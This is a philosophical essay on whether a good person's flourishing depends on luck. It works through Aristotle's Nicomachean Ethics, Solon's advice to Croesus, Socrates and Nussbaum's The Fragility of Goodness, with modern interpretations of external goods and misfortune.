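# How far a flourishing life depends on luck, and whether some goods need exposure to loss

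## The question: can a good person's life be ruined by bad luck?

Priam, in Greek legend, was the last king of Troy. He was rich and powerful for most of a long life and had many children. When he was old, a Greek army sacked his city, and he, his children and his grandchildren were all killed or enslaved, according to an editor's note in *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, a plain-English version of the first book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, used Priam in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* as his example of great prosperity followed by great misfortune, and remarked that no one calls a man happy who has ended so wretchedly. He does not describe Priam's character there. Few people find it puzzling when a tyrant comes to a bad end, so it helps to suppose that Priam was a good man who ruled justly and loved his sons. The question is then whether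 he lived well.

Greek thinkers disagreed about whether bad luck can ruin a good person's life. Socrates, and later the Stoics, held that nothing outside a person's character can do that person real harm. Aristotle thought that living well consists in acting well, but that it also takes friends, resources and some good fortune. Modern moral philosophers had paid the dispute rather little attention when Martha Nussbaum (1986) took it up again in *The Fragility of Goodness*. She broadly sided with Aristotle and also argued, more contentiously, that some human goods, including love and courage, would lose some of their worth if people made them perfectly safe.

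### Flourishing, virtue and activity

The central Greek word is *eudaimonia*, which English translators usually render, misleadingly, as "happiness". In a note to her opening chapter, *Luck and ethics*, Nussbaum explains that modern readers take happiness to be a feeling of contentment, whereas most Greeks meant something active, close to living a good life for a human being. She mentions John Cooper's suggestion, "human flourishing", which is a better translation. The question about Priam is therefore whether he was still flourishing on the last night of Troy, not how he felt.

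Before defining the highest human good in chapter 7, Aristotle sets two conditions it must meet. It must be final, meaning that people always choose it for itself and never for the sake of anything else. Wealth plainly fails this condition. Honour and virtue come closer, since people would want them even if nothing came of them, but people also want them for the sake of flourishing. The highest good must also be self-sufficient, meaning that it makes life desirable and "lacking in nothing". By this Aristotle means enough for someone with parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens, not just enough for a solitary person.

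Aristotle then asks whether human beings have a characteristic function, as flute-players and sculptors do. It cannot be growth and nutrition, which plants share, or perception, which horses and oxen share. That leaves an active life guided by reason. A good lyre-player does the same thing as any other lyre-player but does it well, which means doing it with the excellence that belongs to it. So the human good is "activity of soul in accordance with virtue". Should there turn out to be more than one virtue, the activity must express whichever of them is finest and most complete. Aristotle adds the condition "in a complete life", because one fine day does not make a person happy, just as one swallow does not make a summer.

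The argument is weak at one step, because an activity that is peculiar to human beings is not obviously good for them. But a reader who doubts that step can still accept that flourishing is something a person does and that it takes a lifetime. These two features of the definition matter for luck because other people and events can stop someone from acting, and a great deal can go wrong over a lifetime.

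The Greek word for virtue, *arete*, is broader than the English one. It means a settled excellence, and it covers qualities of mind such as practical wisdom as well as virtues of character such as justice and courage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* describes Aristotle's virtues of character as "complex rational, emotional and social skills", so virtue is not mainly a matter of obeying rules. Aristotle separates having a virtue from using it. A brave man is still brave when he is asleep. He could in principle keep his virtue through a lifetime of inactivity or the worst sufferings, but Aristotle says that no one would call him happy "unless he were maintaining a thesis at all costs". He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to people who compete and win, however strong and handsome the spectators may be.

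Virtuous activity is thus the core of flourishing, and virtue alone is not enough for it. A just king enslaved by his enemies may be as just as he ever was, but he has no court in which to judge cases.

### What lies outside a person's control

Following earlier philosophers, Aristotle divides goods into three classes. Goods of the soul include virtue and virtuous activity, goods of the body include health and strength, and external goods include friends, children, wealth, political power and good standing. He regards goods of the soul as goods in the fullest sense, and he counts flourishing among them because it is an activity of the soul. But he adds almost immediately that flourishing evidently "needs the external goods as well".

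For convenience, "external goods" here includes goods of the body, since people do not fully control those either. A fever can take away a person's health as suddenly as a fire can take away a house. Aristotle also groups the two kinds together, listing beauty with good birth and good children among the things whose absence spoils a happy life. Nussbaum (2001), in *The vulnerability of the good human life*, quotes a line from the *Magna Moralia*, a treatise attributed to Aristotle, that describes external goods as "in the control of luck".

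In *Luck and ethics*, Nussbaum uses "luck" to translate *tuche*, by which she means whatever happens to a person that does not come about through that person's own agency. Such events need not be random or uncaused. Greek commanders worked for years to sack Troy, but for Priam its fall was still a matter of luck, as was his earlier good fortune in being born to a throne. Nussbaum is concerned with how luck affects people who already have some excellence to exercise, so she leaves aside the luck of birth or constitution that gives some people more of the abilities that living well requires. She also leaves aside the effects of luck on mere contentment.

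### Solon and Socrates

Aristotle reports at the end of chapter 8 that some people identify flourishing with good fortune and others with virtue. A famous saying comes close to each view.

The case for fortune comes from a story in Book I of Herodotus's history about Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, and Croesus, the rich king of Lydia. Croesus has his servants show Solon the treasuries, then asks him who is the happiest man he has ever seen. Solon names Tellus of Athens, who lived in a flourishing city, had fine sons, saw all his grandchildren survive, and was comfortably off. Tellus died in battle just after routing the enemy, and the Athenians gave him a public funeral. Solon ranks Cleobis and Bito second. They were prize-winning athletes who harnessed themselves to a cart and pulled their mother forty-five furlongs to a festival. She prayed for them to receive the highest blessing open to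 mortals, and they lay down to sleep in the temple and never woke up.

Croesus is furious that Solon does not rank him among the happiest men. Solon replies that seventy years contain 26,250 days, counting the extra months added to correct the calendar, and that no two of them bring the same events. "Hence man is wholly accident," he concludes. He says of anyone still living, "Call him, however, until he die, not happy but fortunate." Croesus later lost a son in a hunting accident, then lost his kingdom, and spent his last years serving a foreign king.

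The conversation almost certainly never took place. *Croesus and Solon*, a chapter of modern commentary on Herodotus, notes that the dates make the meeting impossible and that ancient readers already knew it. Plutarch retold the story anyway, because he thought it beautiful and true. The saying is therefore only attributed to Solon, and its meaning is ambiguous. The same commentary cites M. Lloyd's suggestion that the two examples illustrate different claims. Tellus shows that it is *safe* to call people happy only once they are dead, because until then their fortunes may turn. Cleobis and Bito seem to show that people *are* happy only once they are dead. Aristotle, in the next chapter of the *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life* translation, finds the second idea absurd, at least for anyone who thinks happiness is an activity. The first, more cautious claim has lasted. It is still unsettling,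 because if people must keep the good things to the very end to count as happy, a disaster at seventy can overturn a judgement that seemed secure a year earlier.

Little of Tellus's happiness was his own doing. He fought bravely, and presumably he brought up his sons well. But he did not make Athens prosper, and in an age of high child mortality no grandfather could ensure that every grandchild grew up. The commentary compares his life with a list of the parts of happiness in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. The list includes noble birth, friends, wealth, children, health, beauty, strength and reputation, with good luck and virtue as the last two items, so virtue is one good among a dozen or so on it.

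In 399 BC an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death. In Plato's *Apology*, he tells the jurors afterwards that "no evil can come to a good man", alive or dead. He is not angry with his accusers. He says they deserve blame for meaning to injure him, but he evidently does not believe that they succeeded. His last request is that the Athenians pester his sons, as he used to pester the Athenians, if the boys grow up caring more for money than for virtue.

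Socrates' argument in that speech is partly religious, since he adds that God does not neglect a good man and that his own fate has not come about by chance, but his claim does not depend on the theology. Nussbaum's *Preface to the revised edition* describes it as the view that everything relevant to a flourishing life is safe so long as virtue is safe. The Stoics later defended it in this form. On Solon's view, the Greeks damaged Priam's life almost as much as anything could when they killed his sons and burned his palace. On Socrates' view, they could do all this without affecting what determined whether he lived well.

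Aristotle thought that opinions held by many people, or by a few eminent ones, were unlikely to be entirely wrong, and he tried to keep something from both sides. In chapter 9 he argues against leaving happiness to luck because that would be "a very defective arrangement" for the greatest and noblest of things. This is not a strong argument, since it infers how the world is from how it would be good for the world to be. His definition gives him a better reason. If flourishing is virtuous activity, it cannot be the same thing as good fortune, however much it may depend on it. His verdict on Priam falls between Solon's and Socrates'. He holds that a good man who meets with misfortunes like Priam's never becomes miserable, but will not be blessed either.

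### Nussbaum's *The Fragility of Goodness*

Nussbaum's book is the main modern treatment of the subject. Cambridge University Press published it in 1986 and reissued it in 2001 with a new preface and the text unchanged. It examines what she calls "the aspiration to rational self-sufficiency in Greek ethical thought", meaning the hope that reason could make a good life safe from luck. Self-sufficiency in this sense is immunity to luck, which differs from Aristotle's "lacking in nothing". A life with friends and children, for example, lacks less than a solitary one but has more to lose.

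She traces the hope for immunity from luck, starting with the tragedies of Aeschylus and Sophocles, where luck has a large part in human life that cannot be removed. Plato then tries to put the good life beyond luck's reach, and Aristotle, as she reads him, recovers much of what the tragedians knew. The last chapter returns to Troy with Euripides' play about Priam's widow, Hecuba.

The classicist Bernard Knox, in *The Theater of Ethics* (2004), took "goodness" in the title of Nussbaum's *The Fragility of Goodness* to mean both the ethical quality of a life and its happiness. In her later preface, Nussbaum explains that the word means the human good, *eudaimonia*, rather than goodness of character. The book does discuss how luck shapes character, but its main subject is the gap between being a good person and living a flourishing life. Her thesis is therefore easier to defend than the title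 may suggest, because it requires only that misfortune can spoil a good person's life, not that it makes the person any worse.

A *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* review of the reissue of *The Fragility of Goodness* (2002) called her three-stage historical scheme "procrustean", regretted that the Stoics hardly appear, and pointed out that she struggles with the part of the *Ethics* where Aristotle ranks a life of contemplation highest, which sounds much like Plato. These are fair complaints about how she reads particular texts, but they don't settle whether bad luck can ruin a good person's life.

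### Needing luck, needing exposure, and protecting people

Three questions tend to run together in this material, and an answer to any of them leaves the others open.

To say that a good life needs luck is to say that external goods matter to flourishing and that no one fully controls them. These goods may matter instrumentally, by helping to bring about a good life, as money helps a generous person to give. They may also be constitutive, or part of what living well is, as many people believe friendship is. Nussbaum thinks they can be both. Anyone who agrees with her will see Priam's losses as real, but may still wish that flourishing did not depend on luck and that his sons had been safe from the start.

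The fragility thesis is the claim that some goods are valuable partly because people can lose them. This is a much stranger suggestion than the claim that flourishing depends on luck, and someone could accept everything Aristotle says about friends and fortune while rejecting it. Nobody supposes that health would be worth less if it were guaranteed. Yet *Luck and ethics* begins with a line in which the poet Pindar compares human excellence to a growing vine, and Nussbaum draws from it the thought that "part of the peculiar beauty of human excellence just is its vulnerability". Her example is Odysseus, who turned down an unageing goddess and went home to a mortal wife. Courage is a plainer example because, as Knox reports her view, it exists only where people face death or serious damage.

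How far flourishing depends on luck affects what a powerful protector should do. The protector might be a parent, a government or, in time, an AI able to foresee and prevent much of what now goes wrong in people's lives. If Priam's flourishing depended on his city and his sons, anyone who could have saved them had a strong reason to do it. The fragility thesis gives a protector some reason to hold back, but it is unclear how strong that reason is, since no sane person would let a city burn so that its king could show courage. A protector would have to know which goods suffer from being made safe, and how much loss they are worth. It would also matter whether people shielded from hardship cope worse when it comes, which philosophy alone cannot answer.

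## Why acting well requires friends, resources and health

Aristotle makes his main case for external goods in about ten lines at the end of *Nicomachean Ethics* I.8 (1099a31–b8). By then he has defined flourishing as virtuous activity and is checking the definition against common opinions about happiness. Most of them fit easily, including the view that happiness involves pleasure, because a person who does not enjoy acting justly is not just. The view that happiness also requires prosperity is harder to fit, because if flourishing is something a person does, it is not obvious why money or children should matter.

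### The argument of I.8

Aristotle's answer is that these things matter because of their effect on action. The core of the argument is three lines long:

1. Flourishing is virtuous activity.
2. Fine action is impossible, or not easy, without external goods.
3. So flourishing needs external goods.

He supports line 2 with two observations. People do many fine things by using friends, wealth and political power as tools, and lacking such things as good birth, good children or beauty spoils a man's blessedness. He expects his audience to accept the second claim without proof. He thinks they will agree that a man who is very ugly, low-born, or solitary and childless is hardly happy, and that a man with thoroughly bad children or friends, or with good ones who have died, is perhaps even less happy.

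Gasser-Wingate's *Aristotle on Self-Sufficiency, External Goods, and Contemplation* collects later passages in which Aristotle expands on the remark about tools. A munificent person, whose virtue is to spend large sums with good taste, needs large sums. A magnanimous person needs honours that match their high self-esteem. Even a just person needs other people to treat justly. Aristotle's general rule is that "more things are needed the greater and nobler the deeds". Contemplation is the exception, because a philosopher who has the necessities of life can think alone.

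Aristotle does not mention health in the I.8 passage, but in Book VII he says that the happy person needs goods of the body, such as health, as well as external goods and good fortune, so that nothing impedes what he does. He does not think anyone needs a great deal. Jimenez, in *Aristotle on Enduring Evils While Staying Happy*, cites his remark that people can act nobly "without ruling earth and sea", and that private citizens seem to do so at least as often as rulers. Eric Brown, in *Wishing for Fortune, Choosing Activity*, warns against relying too heavily on this remark, because it comes from a discussion of the philosopher's life, which needs less than the politician's.

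The remark about birth, children and beauty is harder to interpret. The translation *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life* introduces it with "Likewise" and says that lacking these goods "can infect our happiness", as if they mattered to happiness directly. The Greek links this remark more definitely to the one about tools, using a pair of particles that mean roughly "on the one hand" and "on the other". Brown and Hirji (2020), in *External Goods and the Complete Exercise of Virtue in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, both conclude that Aristotle offers the two remarks together as reasons why fine *action* needs external goods. On this reading, the definition of flourishing as virtuous activity can stand, but Aristotle must explain how childlessness gets in the way of fine action. If childlessness instead spoils blessedness directly, children look like a part of flourishing, and the definition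 is too narrow.

Aristotle says only that acting virtuously without external goods is "impossible" or "not easy", so he cannot conclude that nobody can flourish without them. Brown therefore takes "needs" loosely, as when we say that someone who lives ten miles from campus needs a car to get there, although that person could cycle or jog. In this sense, a poor, ugly and childless man may still flourish, but it is unlikely. Brown also suggests that "impossible" might apply to the tools and "not easy" to the rest. This is sensible enough, since a man needs money to give it away but does not need good looks.

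In *Happiness and the External Goods*, Timothy Roche (2014) asks why someone who can still act virtuously, but only with difficulty, should lose his happiness because of that difficulty. Roche looks for the answer in Aristotle's account of pleasure. Aristotle holds that pleasure either is unimpeded activity or accompanies it, and that no activity is complete while something impedes it. Because happiness is complete, a person whose every good deed is a struggle against illness or poverty has less of what Aristotle means by happiness. The comparison between jogging and driving to campus therefore slightly understates the loss, since the jogger reaches the same place as the driver.

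### Why virtue should need prosperity at all

People often admire virtue most when things are going badly. Hirji gives the example of a political prisoner under torture, who has far more occasions for courage than a citizen living in peace. Aristotle seems to notice this himself when he says, two chapters later, that nobility "shines through" when someone bears great misfortunes with ease, provided the ease comes from greatness of soul rather than insensibility. A follower of Socrates could go further and say that virtuous activity is whatever a virtuous person would do in the circumstances. On that view, a king could engage in as much virtuous activity in chains as on his throne.

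In *Reason and Emotion*, John Cooper (1999) holds that the good of any living thing lies in exercising its distinctive capacities, unimpeded, over a normal mature life for its species. He also appeals to what is normal to explain why acting well requires external goods. As Hirji reports it, he argues that they supply the "normal and expected contexts for the exercise of the virtues". Good looks, for example, affect which situations a man meets, even though he doesn't use them as a tool for acting temperately. An ugly man will have fewer sexual opportunities than most people, and so fewer occasions to govern his desires well. He may be fully temperate and still exercise that virtue over a narrower range. Cooper found support in ancient commentators, including Alexander of Aphrodisias, who distinguished a flute-player who is healthy and has the flutes he wants from one who has to play in poor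 health on flutes he doesn't want.

Botros called the example of the ugly man "ludicrously contrived". Brown considers this ridicule a distraction, because Cooper needs only the modest claim that these goods give a person's virtue more scope, and Aristotle himself said only that acting well without them is "not easy". Hirji objects more persuasively that although beauty and wealth may bring more occasions for temperance and munificence, peace and safety bring fewer for courage. If what mattered was the range of occasions, a brave man should hope for war. Cooper places the virtuous person "in some vaguely marked out middle ground", neither too poorly nor too well supplied, but gives no principle for finding it. The word "normal" does not help much either. If it means "usual", it includes war and early death, which were common enough in fourth-century Greece, and if it means "suited to virtue",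 it assumes what it was supposed to explain.

### Disappointed wishes

Brown accepts that losing certain goods narrows a person's opportunities, and adds that it also causes pain. He cites I.10, where Aristotle says that great misfortunes spoil blessedness because they "bring pains and impede many activities". He thinks most interpreters have focused on the impeded activities and overlooked the pains.

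To explain the pain, he uses Aristotle's distinction in Book III between wish and choice. People can wish for impossible things, such as never dying, and for things they cannot bring about, such as a particular athlete's victory, but they can choose only what they think is in their own power. They also wish for ends and choose the steps towards them, so a man wishes to be healthy and chooses to exercise. People can wish for most of the goods on Aristotle's awkward list but cannot choose them. Nobody chooses his ancestors, and exercise and cosmetics can improve a face only so much. A couple may choose to have children but cannot choose to have good ones, as Socrates liked to point out by naming great Athenians whose sons were worthless.

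When such wishes are not fulfilled, the person feels pain, which reduces the pleasure of acting well. For Aristotle this makes the action itself worse. He ranks a temperate man, who feels no pull towards excess, above a self-controlled man who feels it and resists, whereas many people would say that struggle makes a good deed more virtuous. So a grieving father who deals fairly with his neighbours still acts justly, but without the whole-hearted pleasure of the best just action. Lacking what everyone wishes for also limits a person's opportunities, because other people give their best ones to those who have it.

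A Stoic would ask why anyone should keep wishing for things he cannot control, when he could prefer to have good children and act accordingly without staking his happiness on the outcome. Brown replies that a virtuous person has to value things correctly, and that human nature requires stronger attachments than Stoic preferences. He rejects the easier reply that no human being could live as the Stoic proposes. He admits that his own reply is a "broadly empirical" claim. It is also a large claim, and on this interpretation much of Aristotle's position depends on it.

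Hirji objects that disappointed wishes are not the basic reason why such losses are bad. A virtuous person wishes for good things because they are good, so if losing them is bad, the reason should lie in their worth rather than in the feelings that respond to it. Brown can answer part of this objection, since he thinks a virtuous person wishes for some things for their own sake, and may bake a friend a cake simply because he wishes the friend well. But on Brown's account, the failed wish and its effect on later action are still what damage flourishing.

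### Just punishment and the ends of action

Hirji's own solution starts from a neglected passage. In *Politics* VII.13, Aristotle repeats that happiness is the exercise of virtue and adds that the exercise must be complete, "not conditional, but absolute". His example is punishment. When a judge gives a thief a fair sentence, the act is virtuous because it comes from justice. But Aristotle says such acts are good "only because we cannot do without" them, and it would be better if no person or city ever needed them. A sentence removes something bad, or is the lesser of two evils. Actions that aim at honour and advantage, as when the same judge helps to confer an honour on someone who has earned it, create something good, and Aristotle calls them absolutely the best. Both actions exercise the judge's justice, but only conferring the honour exercises it completely, and only complete exercise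 makes up happiness.

Aristotle then applies the distinction to luck. A good man "may make the best even of poverty and disease", but he can attain happiness only under the opposite conditions. Aristotle adds that external goods still do not cause happiness, and that thinking they do is like crediting a brilliant performance to the lyre instead of the player.

Hirji distinguishes complete from conditional exercise of virtue by what the action aims at. Some things, like knowledge or the enjoyment of health, are good for human beings as such, while others are good only for someone in a particular condition. Thin broth is good for an invalid, and an amputation may be good for someone with a diseased leg, though there is nothing good about losing a leg. A person exercises virtue completely when the end of his action is good without qualification. If the best he can do is aim at something good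 only because the alternatives are worse, he exercises his virtue conditionally, however admirable he is.

Aristotle's discussion of "mixed actions" in *Nicomachean Ethics* III.1 offers further support. A ship's captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm to save himself and his crew. A man does something shameful because a tyrant holds his family and will kill them if he refuses. Aristotle calls such actions mixed because they seem partly voluntary and partly not. Nobody would choose them in themselves, but these people choose them in the circumstances to avoid something worse. Aristotle concludes that they are closer to voluntary. Hirji focuses on how misfortune has limited these people's options. However skilful and decent the captain is, the best he can do is sacrifice his cargo. Some situations leave even worse options. Jimenez notes that Aristotle thinks a person should die rather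 than do certain things, such as kill his own mother, and that neither course will make him happy.

Without enough external goods, a virtuous person's best option will often be only the least bad one. Hirji compares this person to a shoemaker who has only scraps of poor leather. The shoemaker may show great skill in making a wearable pair from them, but she has not made excellent shoes, which are the aim of her craft.

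### Two soldiers

War is the natural test of this, because courage seems to need hardship more than any other virtue does. Two soldiers might be equally brave and equally likely to be killed, but one is holding a position so that his city can have peace and security, while the other belongs to an army that is certain to lose. The second soldier's only choices are to die fighting or to surrender and be enslaved, and he chooses to fight even though nothing he does will save anything.

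On Hirji's reading, both men act courageously, but only the man fighting for peace exercises courage completely, because peace is good without qualification. The other man stands his ground to avoid a greater evil. Similarly, if a guard orders an innocent prisoner to beat another inmate or take the beating himself, courage may require him to take it. He does right, but he achieves nothing good beyond preventing something worse. Virtue can therefore be most visible in a prison cell even if the prisoner can't exercise it completely, which answers the original puzzle. Jimenez observes that misfortune is useful as a test, since it shows who a person's real friends are and what his character is like.

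Robert Heinaman (1993), in *Rationality, Eudaimonia and Kakodaimonia in Aristotle*, also relies on the *Politics* passage but reads it more harshly. As Hirji describes his view, a virtuous action counts towards flourishing only if it is pleasant, successful and worth doing in itself, and is in no way evil. Few actions on a battlefield meet those conditions, since a soldier must either run away, which is cowardly, or stay and kill and maim people. Heinaman concludes that many standard cases of courage are only conditional exercises of virtue, so neither soldier's action counts towards flourishing. He does not think that they act irrationally, arguing in part that a person can have good reason to pursue something worthwhile, or to prevent an evil, even when his own flourishing is out of reach.

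Heinaman's view has some support in *Politics* VII.14, where Aristotle writes that war must be for the sake of peace, and necessary things for the sake of noble ones. This suggests that fighting is merely necessary. Hirji replies that the line concerns what people should fight *for*, and does not class every act of war as merely necessary. She also cites *Nicomachean Ethics* X.7, which is hard for Heinaman to accommodate. Aristotle there ranks political and military actions above other virtuous actions in nobility and greatness, even while he complains that they leave no leisure and that nobody should choose them for their own sake. It would be odd to rank them so highly if they typically added nothing to a flourishing life.

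Her own account, however, depends entirely on how one describes the end of an action, a weakness she partly admits. She leaves open why the captain's end is the destruction of his cargo and not the saving of his crew, and says only that Aristotle seems to think each action has one privileged description. The soldiers raise the same difficulty. Peace can look like the mere absence of war, and the doomed man might say that he was dying free, not avoiding slavery. Zavaliy (2022), in *What Are We Fighting For?*, starts from Aristotle's thesis that courage means overcoming the fear of death in war for a noble cause, and asks what could count as such a cause. If courage always requires one, the doomed soldier is courageous only if he has a noble end, and it then takes more argument to show that this end is good only conditionally.

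Hirji also leaves open whether a person must achieve the good end or only aim at it. Suppose the first soldier holds his position all day while someone else opens the city gates. If aiming is enough, he has exercised courage completely despite the betrayal. If he has to succeed, luck affects both which actions are open to him and whether the one he chose was of the best kind.

### Which of these goods only an aristocrat would miss

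Some items on Aristotle's list deserve less respect than others. Good birth is plainly aristocratic. In the *Rhetoric* he explains it as belonging to an old people or family with distinguished founders and many distinguished members since. Munificence and magnanimity are rich men's virtues, and few people in a Greek city could obtain political power. Brown says that virtuous activity, for Aristotle, must live up to aristocratic ideals and so needs some of the aristocrat's tools. Heuses only masculine pronouns when reporting Aristotle's views, to avoid making them look more inclusive than they were. Paula Gottlieb, introducing a short book on Aristotle's ethics, grants that he wrote for upper-class men and denigrated women, slaves and artisans, but thinks his general theory of the happy life can apply to everyone.

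Hirji tries to defend even the doubtful items. She suggests that someone born into a poor black neighbourhood may become a good man against the odds, then find that he can support his family only by taking demeaning work for less than a living wage or by selling drugs. Either way, he is choosing the least bad option, while a man from a respected family can go into politics and do some good. She is more tentative about beauty. A very ugly person may find it hard to form close friendships, especially romantic ones, and these give people many of their chances to act for an end that is simply good, a friend's flourishing. Aristotle wonders in the *Eudemian Ethics* whether a man who smells terrible could keep a virtuous friend. The I.8 passage goes on to mention someone *very* ugly, so being reasonably presentable may be enough.

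These examples are partly persuasive, but they change the claim. Low birth limits the man in the poor neighbourhood because of how other people treat him and what they have left him to live on. In a fairer city his birth would not limit him, and a good life would no longer require good birth. The same is true to some extent of beauty, but not of health, a modest income, friends, or children who survive. Anyone who loses these, in any society, loses some of what they can act with or act for. The argument of I.8 is most convincing when limited to these goods.

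### Whether external goods are part of flourishing

All the interpretations so far hold that external goods matter only through their effect on action. Roche thinks this is too restrictive. He points to I.10, where Aristotle says that virtuous activities "control" happiness, which does not imply that they are the whole of it. *Happiness and the External Goods* counts at least some external goods as constituents of flourishing, provided that virtuous activity accompanies them and the person who enjoys them uses them in ways compatible with the constant aim of acting virtuously. A tyrant's fortune is therefore not part of a flourishing life, because he lacks virtue.

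This view is attractive because it matches what most people think, and Jimenez reaches a similar one by considering misfortune. She argues that bad luck harms good people both indirectly, by obstructing what they do, and directly, because pain and loss make a life worse however well the person responds. She notes that in the *Rhetoric* Aristotle calls friends, children, wealth and health "parts" of happiness, though he wrote that book for public speakers, who have to work with what their audiences already believe.

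The main objection comes from the *Ethics* itself. Brown goes through I.8 to I.12 transition by transition and finds that Aristotle keeps returning to the narrow definition and never withdraws it. Early in I.8 he counts it in the definition's favour that happiness is placed among goods of the soul and not among external goods, which would be odd if he thought external goods were parts of happiness. In I.10 he does describe the happy man as active in accordance with complete virtue and sufficiently supplied with external goods over a complete life. But there he is answering Solon, who was worried about the future. To know whether a man will go on acting well, one has to ask whether his supplies will last, so Aristotle has a reason to mention external goods without making them part of happiness.

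Jay Elliott doubts that anyone has yet shown how Aristotle can hold both that happiness is virtuous activity and that it needs external goods. If nobody can, Elliott thinks, philosophers should either take the Stoics much more seriously or move much further from Aristotle than they have so far. This may be too pessimistic, since Hirji's account at least makes the two claims consistent, but Elliott's doubt is still a good reason not to assume that Aristotle offers an easy middle position.

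### The loss of a child

The dispute over the Greek affects how we explain why Hector's death in the war damaged the happiness of his father, Priam. According to Hirji, Cooper explains the damage by saying that the death "prevents the subsequent activities he might have engaged in together with" his children. Hirji finds this hard to believe, and most parents would agree with her. The death was bad for Priam partly because Hector was valuable in himself, and not only because it prevented those activities.

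Her own account is better because it includes the value of Priam's son, Hector, in the explanation. Priam's generous actions towards Hector were as good as they were partly because Hector was good and deserved them. When Priam lost Hector, he lost someone of great worth and the chance to act for his sake. Even so, the loss still affects Priam's flourishing through what he can no longer do.

The views also differ on a harder case, in which two fathers have grown sons who sail for a distant colony and never write home. One son arrives and prospers. The other drowns on the way, and his father never hears of it. Neither father will do anything with his son again, so counting lost activities gives the same result for both. The fathers also feel the same, so Brown's appeal to disappointed wishes does not separate the two cases, at least not through the pain that disappointment causes. Anyone who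 still thinks the father of the drowned son has the worse life must hold that a child's being alive and well can be directly part of a parent's good, the kind of view Roche and Jimenez defend.

Someone could hold that the drowning is terrible for the son but makes no difference to how well the father lives, though few parents would accept this about themselves. Aristotle leaves room for the view. He allows that the fortunes of a man's descendants may affect him somehow after he is dead but, as Brown points out, does not say that they alter his happiness. Whether the view is right also affects what could make up for such a death. If the death harmed a parent only by stopping certain activities, then other people to love and other work worth doing could in principle replace everything the parent lost. But if the child mattered in himself, the loss remains, though the parent may come to live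 well again.

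## How misfortune damages a good life

In *Nicomachean Ethics* I.9–11, Aristotle turns from what flourishing needs to how a person can lose it. He first asks whether it comes from learning or habit, from the gods, or by chance. He calls flourishing godlike, but he thinks people reach it through virtue and training. It can therefore be widely shared, since anyone who is not "maimed" in their capacity for virtue may win it by study and care. A boy is too young for the actions that flourishing consists in, so people who call him happy are congratulating him on his prospects.

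Aristotle denies that flourishing comes from luck, but he ends the chapter with Priam, who lost it through bad luck. The two claims are compatible, because bad luck can ruin a flourishing life even if good luck can't produce one. But Aristotle still has to explain how much damage bad luck can do.

### Solon's advice to wait

Solon told Croesus to call nobody happy until he was dead. Aristotle objects, in chapter 10 of *Book 1* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that this leads to a paradox. If Tellus of Athens was happy, he was happy at some time, and it would be strange if his neighbours could not truly say so until that time was over. Aristotle thinks people hesitate because they believe happiness lasts but see that luck changes. Anyone who judged a life by its luck would have to call the same man happy, then miserable, then happy again, as if he were a chameleon.

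Aristotle thinks we should not judge lives by their luck. A human life needs some luck, but virtuous activities are what make it happy, and nothing else people do is so lasting. He thinks they last even better than scientific knowledge, because happy people spend their lives on them and so do not forget them. This is partly plausible. Someone who leaves school at eighteen may have forgotten most of her geometry by thirty, but she will have had occasion to be honest nearly every day. However, a person can remember how to act well and still be unable to do it, so the argument better supports the claim that virtue lasts than the claim that virtuous activity does. Aristotle admits a few lines later that misfortune hinders many activities.

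Aristotle concludes that we may call living people happy if they act with complete virtue and have enough external goods, "not for some random period but throughout a complete life". He then asks whether to add that they must go on living this way until death. Since nobody can see the future, he settles for calling people happy if they meet these conditions and will go on meeting them, though only "in a human way". This concedes a good deal to Solon, because if the future counts, whether Priam was flourishing at fifty depended on a war that had not yet begun. Yet in the same chapter Aristotle writes of people being dislodged from happiness and perhaps recovering it, which implies that they had it before. This fits his definition better, because what happens to a man at seventy does not change whether he was acting well at fifty.

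### Whether the dead can be unlucky

If a disaster late in life can overturn a favourable judgment of that life, a disaster after death might do so too. In the legend, the Greeks threw Priam's infant grandson from the walls of Troy after Priam died. Aristotle thinks it would be absurd for a dead man to become happy and wretched by turns as his descendants' fortunes changed, but he finds it equally odd to suppose that their fortunes never affect him. He compares the dead to living people who don't know that their reputation has been damaged or that their child has suffered a misfortune, and he takes seriously the opinion that such things can be bad for them. He therefore has at least some sympathy with the idea that a father's life goes worse if his son drowns, even if the father never learns of it.

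In Book 1, chapter 11, Aristotle settles on a compromise about whether the fortunes of friends and descendants affect the dead. He thinks that denying any effect would be too unfriendly and too far from what people believe. But misfortunes vary in weight, and he says that whether the person they touch is alive matters much more than whether the terrible deeds in a tragedy happen on stage or before the play begins. He also doubts whether the dead share in good or evil at all. If anything does reach them, it must be faint, and it cannot make a happy person unhappy or an unhappy one happy.

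Aristotle's definition of flourishing does not support even a faint effect on the dead, since they do not act. He seems to keep the idea out of respect for common opinion and friendship. He is also not entirely consistent about it. Jimenez quotes his remark in Book III that death is the most frightening thing because nothing is thought to be good or bad for the dead any longer.

### Small losses and great ones

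Aristotle holds that, for the living, the effect of a misfortune depends on its size. Small pieces of luck, good or bad, "do not weigh down the scales of life". Many great successes make a life happier, partly because they add beauty to it and partly because a good person uses them well. Many great misfortunes "crush and disfigure" a life because they bring pain and hinder activity. Aristotle does not say how many misfortunes this takes, or how great they must be. Presumably a failed harvest is not enough, while the loss of a city and a family is. Much of what people fear, such as a long illness or the death of one child, lies between these.

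Aristotle compares the good person who meets misfortune to a general who makes the best use of whatever army he has. The comparison is only partly comforting, because a great general with two hundred exhausted men keeps his skill but will probably lose.

Jimenez argues that misfortune does lasting harm when it leaves good people no room to act nobly in response, since acting nobly can often make up for pain and loss. Priam, who was old when the Greeks took Troy, could do nothing to stop what was happening to him. She finds the same helplessness in Aristotle's discussion of courage. Aristotle denies that a brave man can show courage in a storm at sea or a fatal illness, because the man has no chance to show his strength and there is nothing noble in dying that way. A soldier who dies for his city does choose something noble, and the happier he is, the greater the goods he knowingly loses.

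Aristotle is surely too strict about illness. A dying woman may spend her last months reconciling her children with each other, and few people would say she had nothing noble left to do. But Jimenez's test still holds after this correction. It also explains why dying this way may spoil her life less than a sudden stroke would have, although both cut it short.

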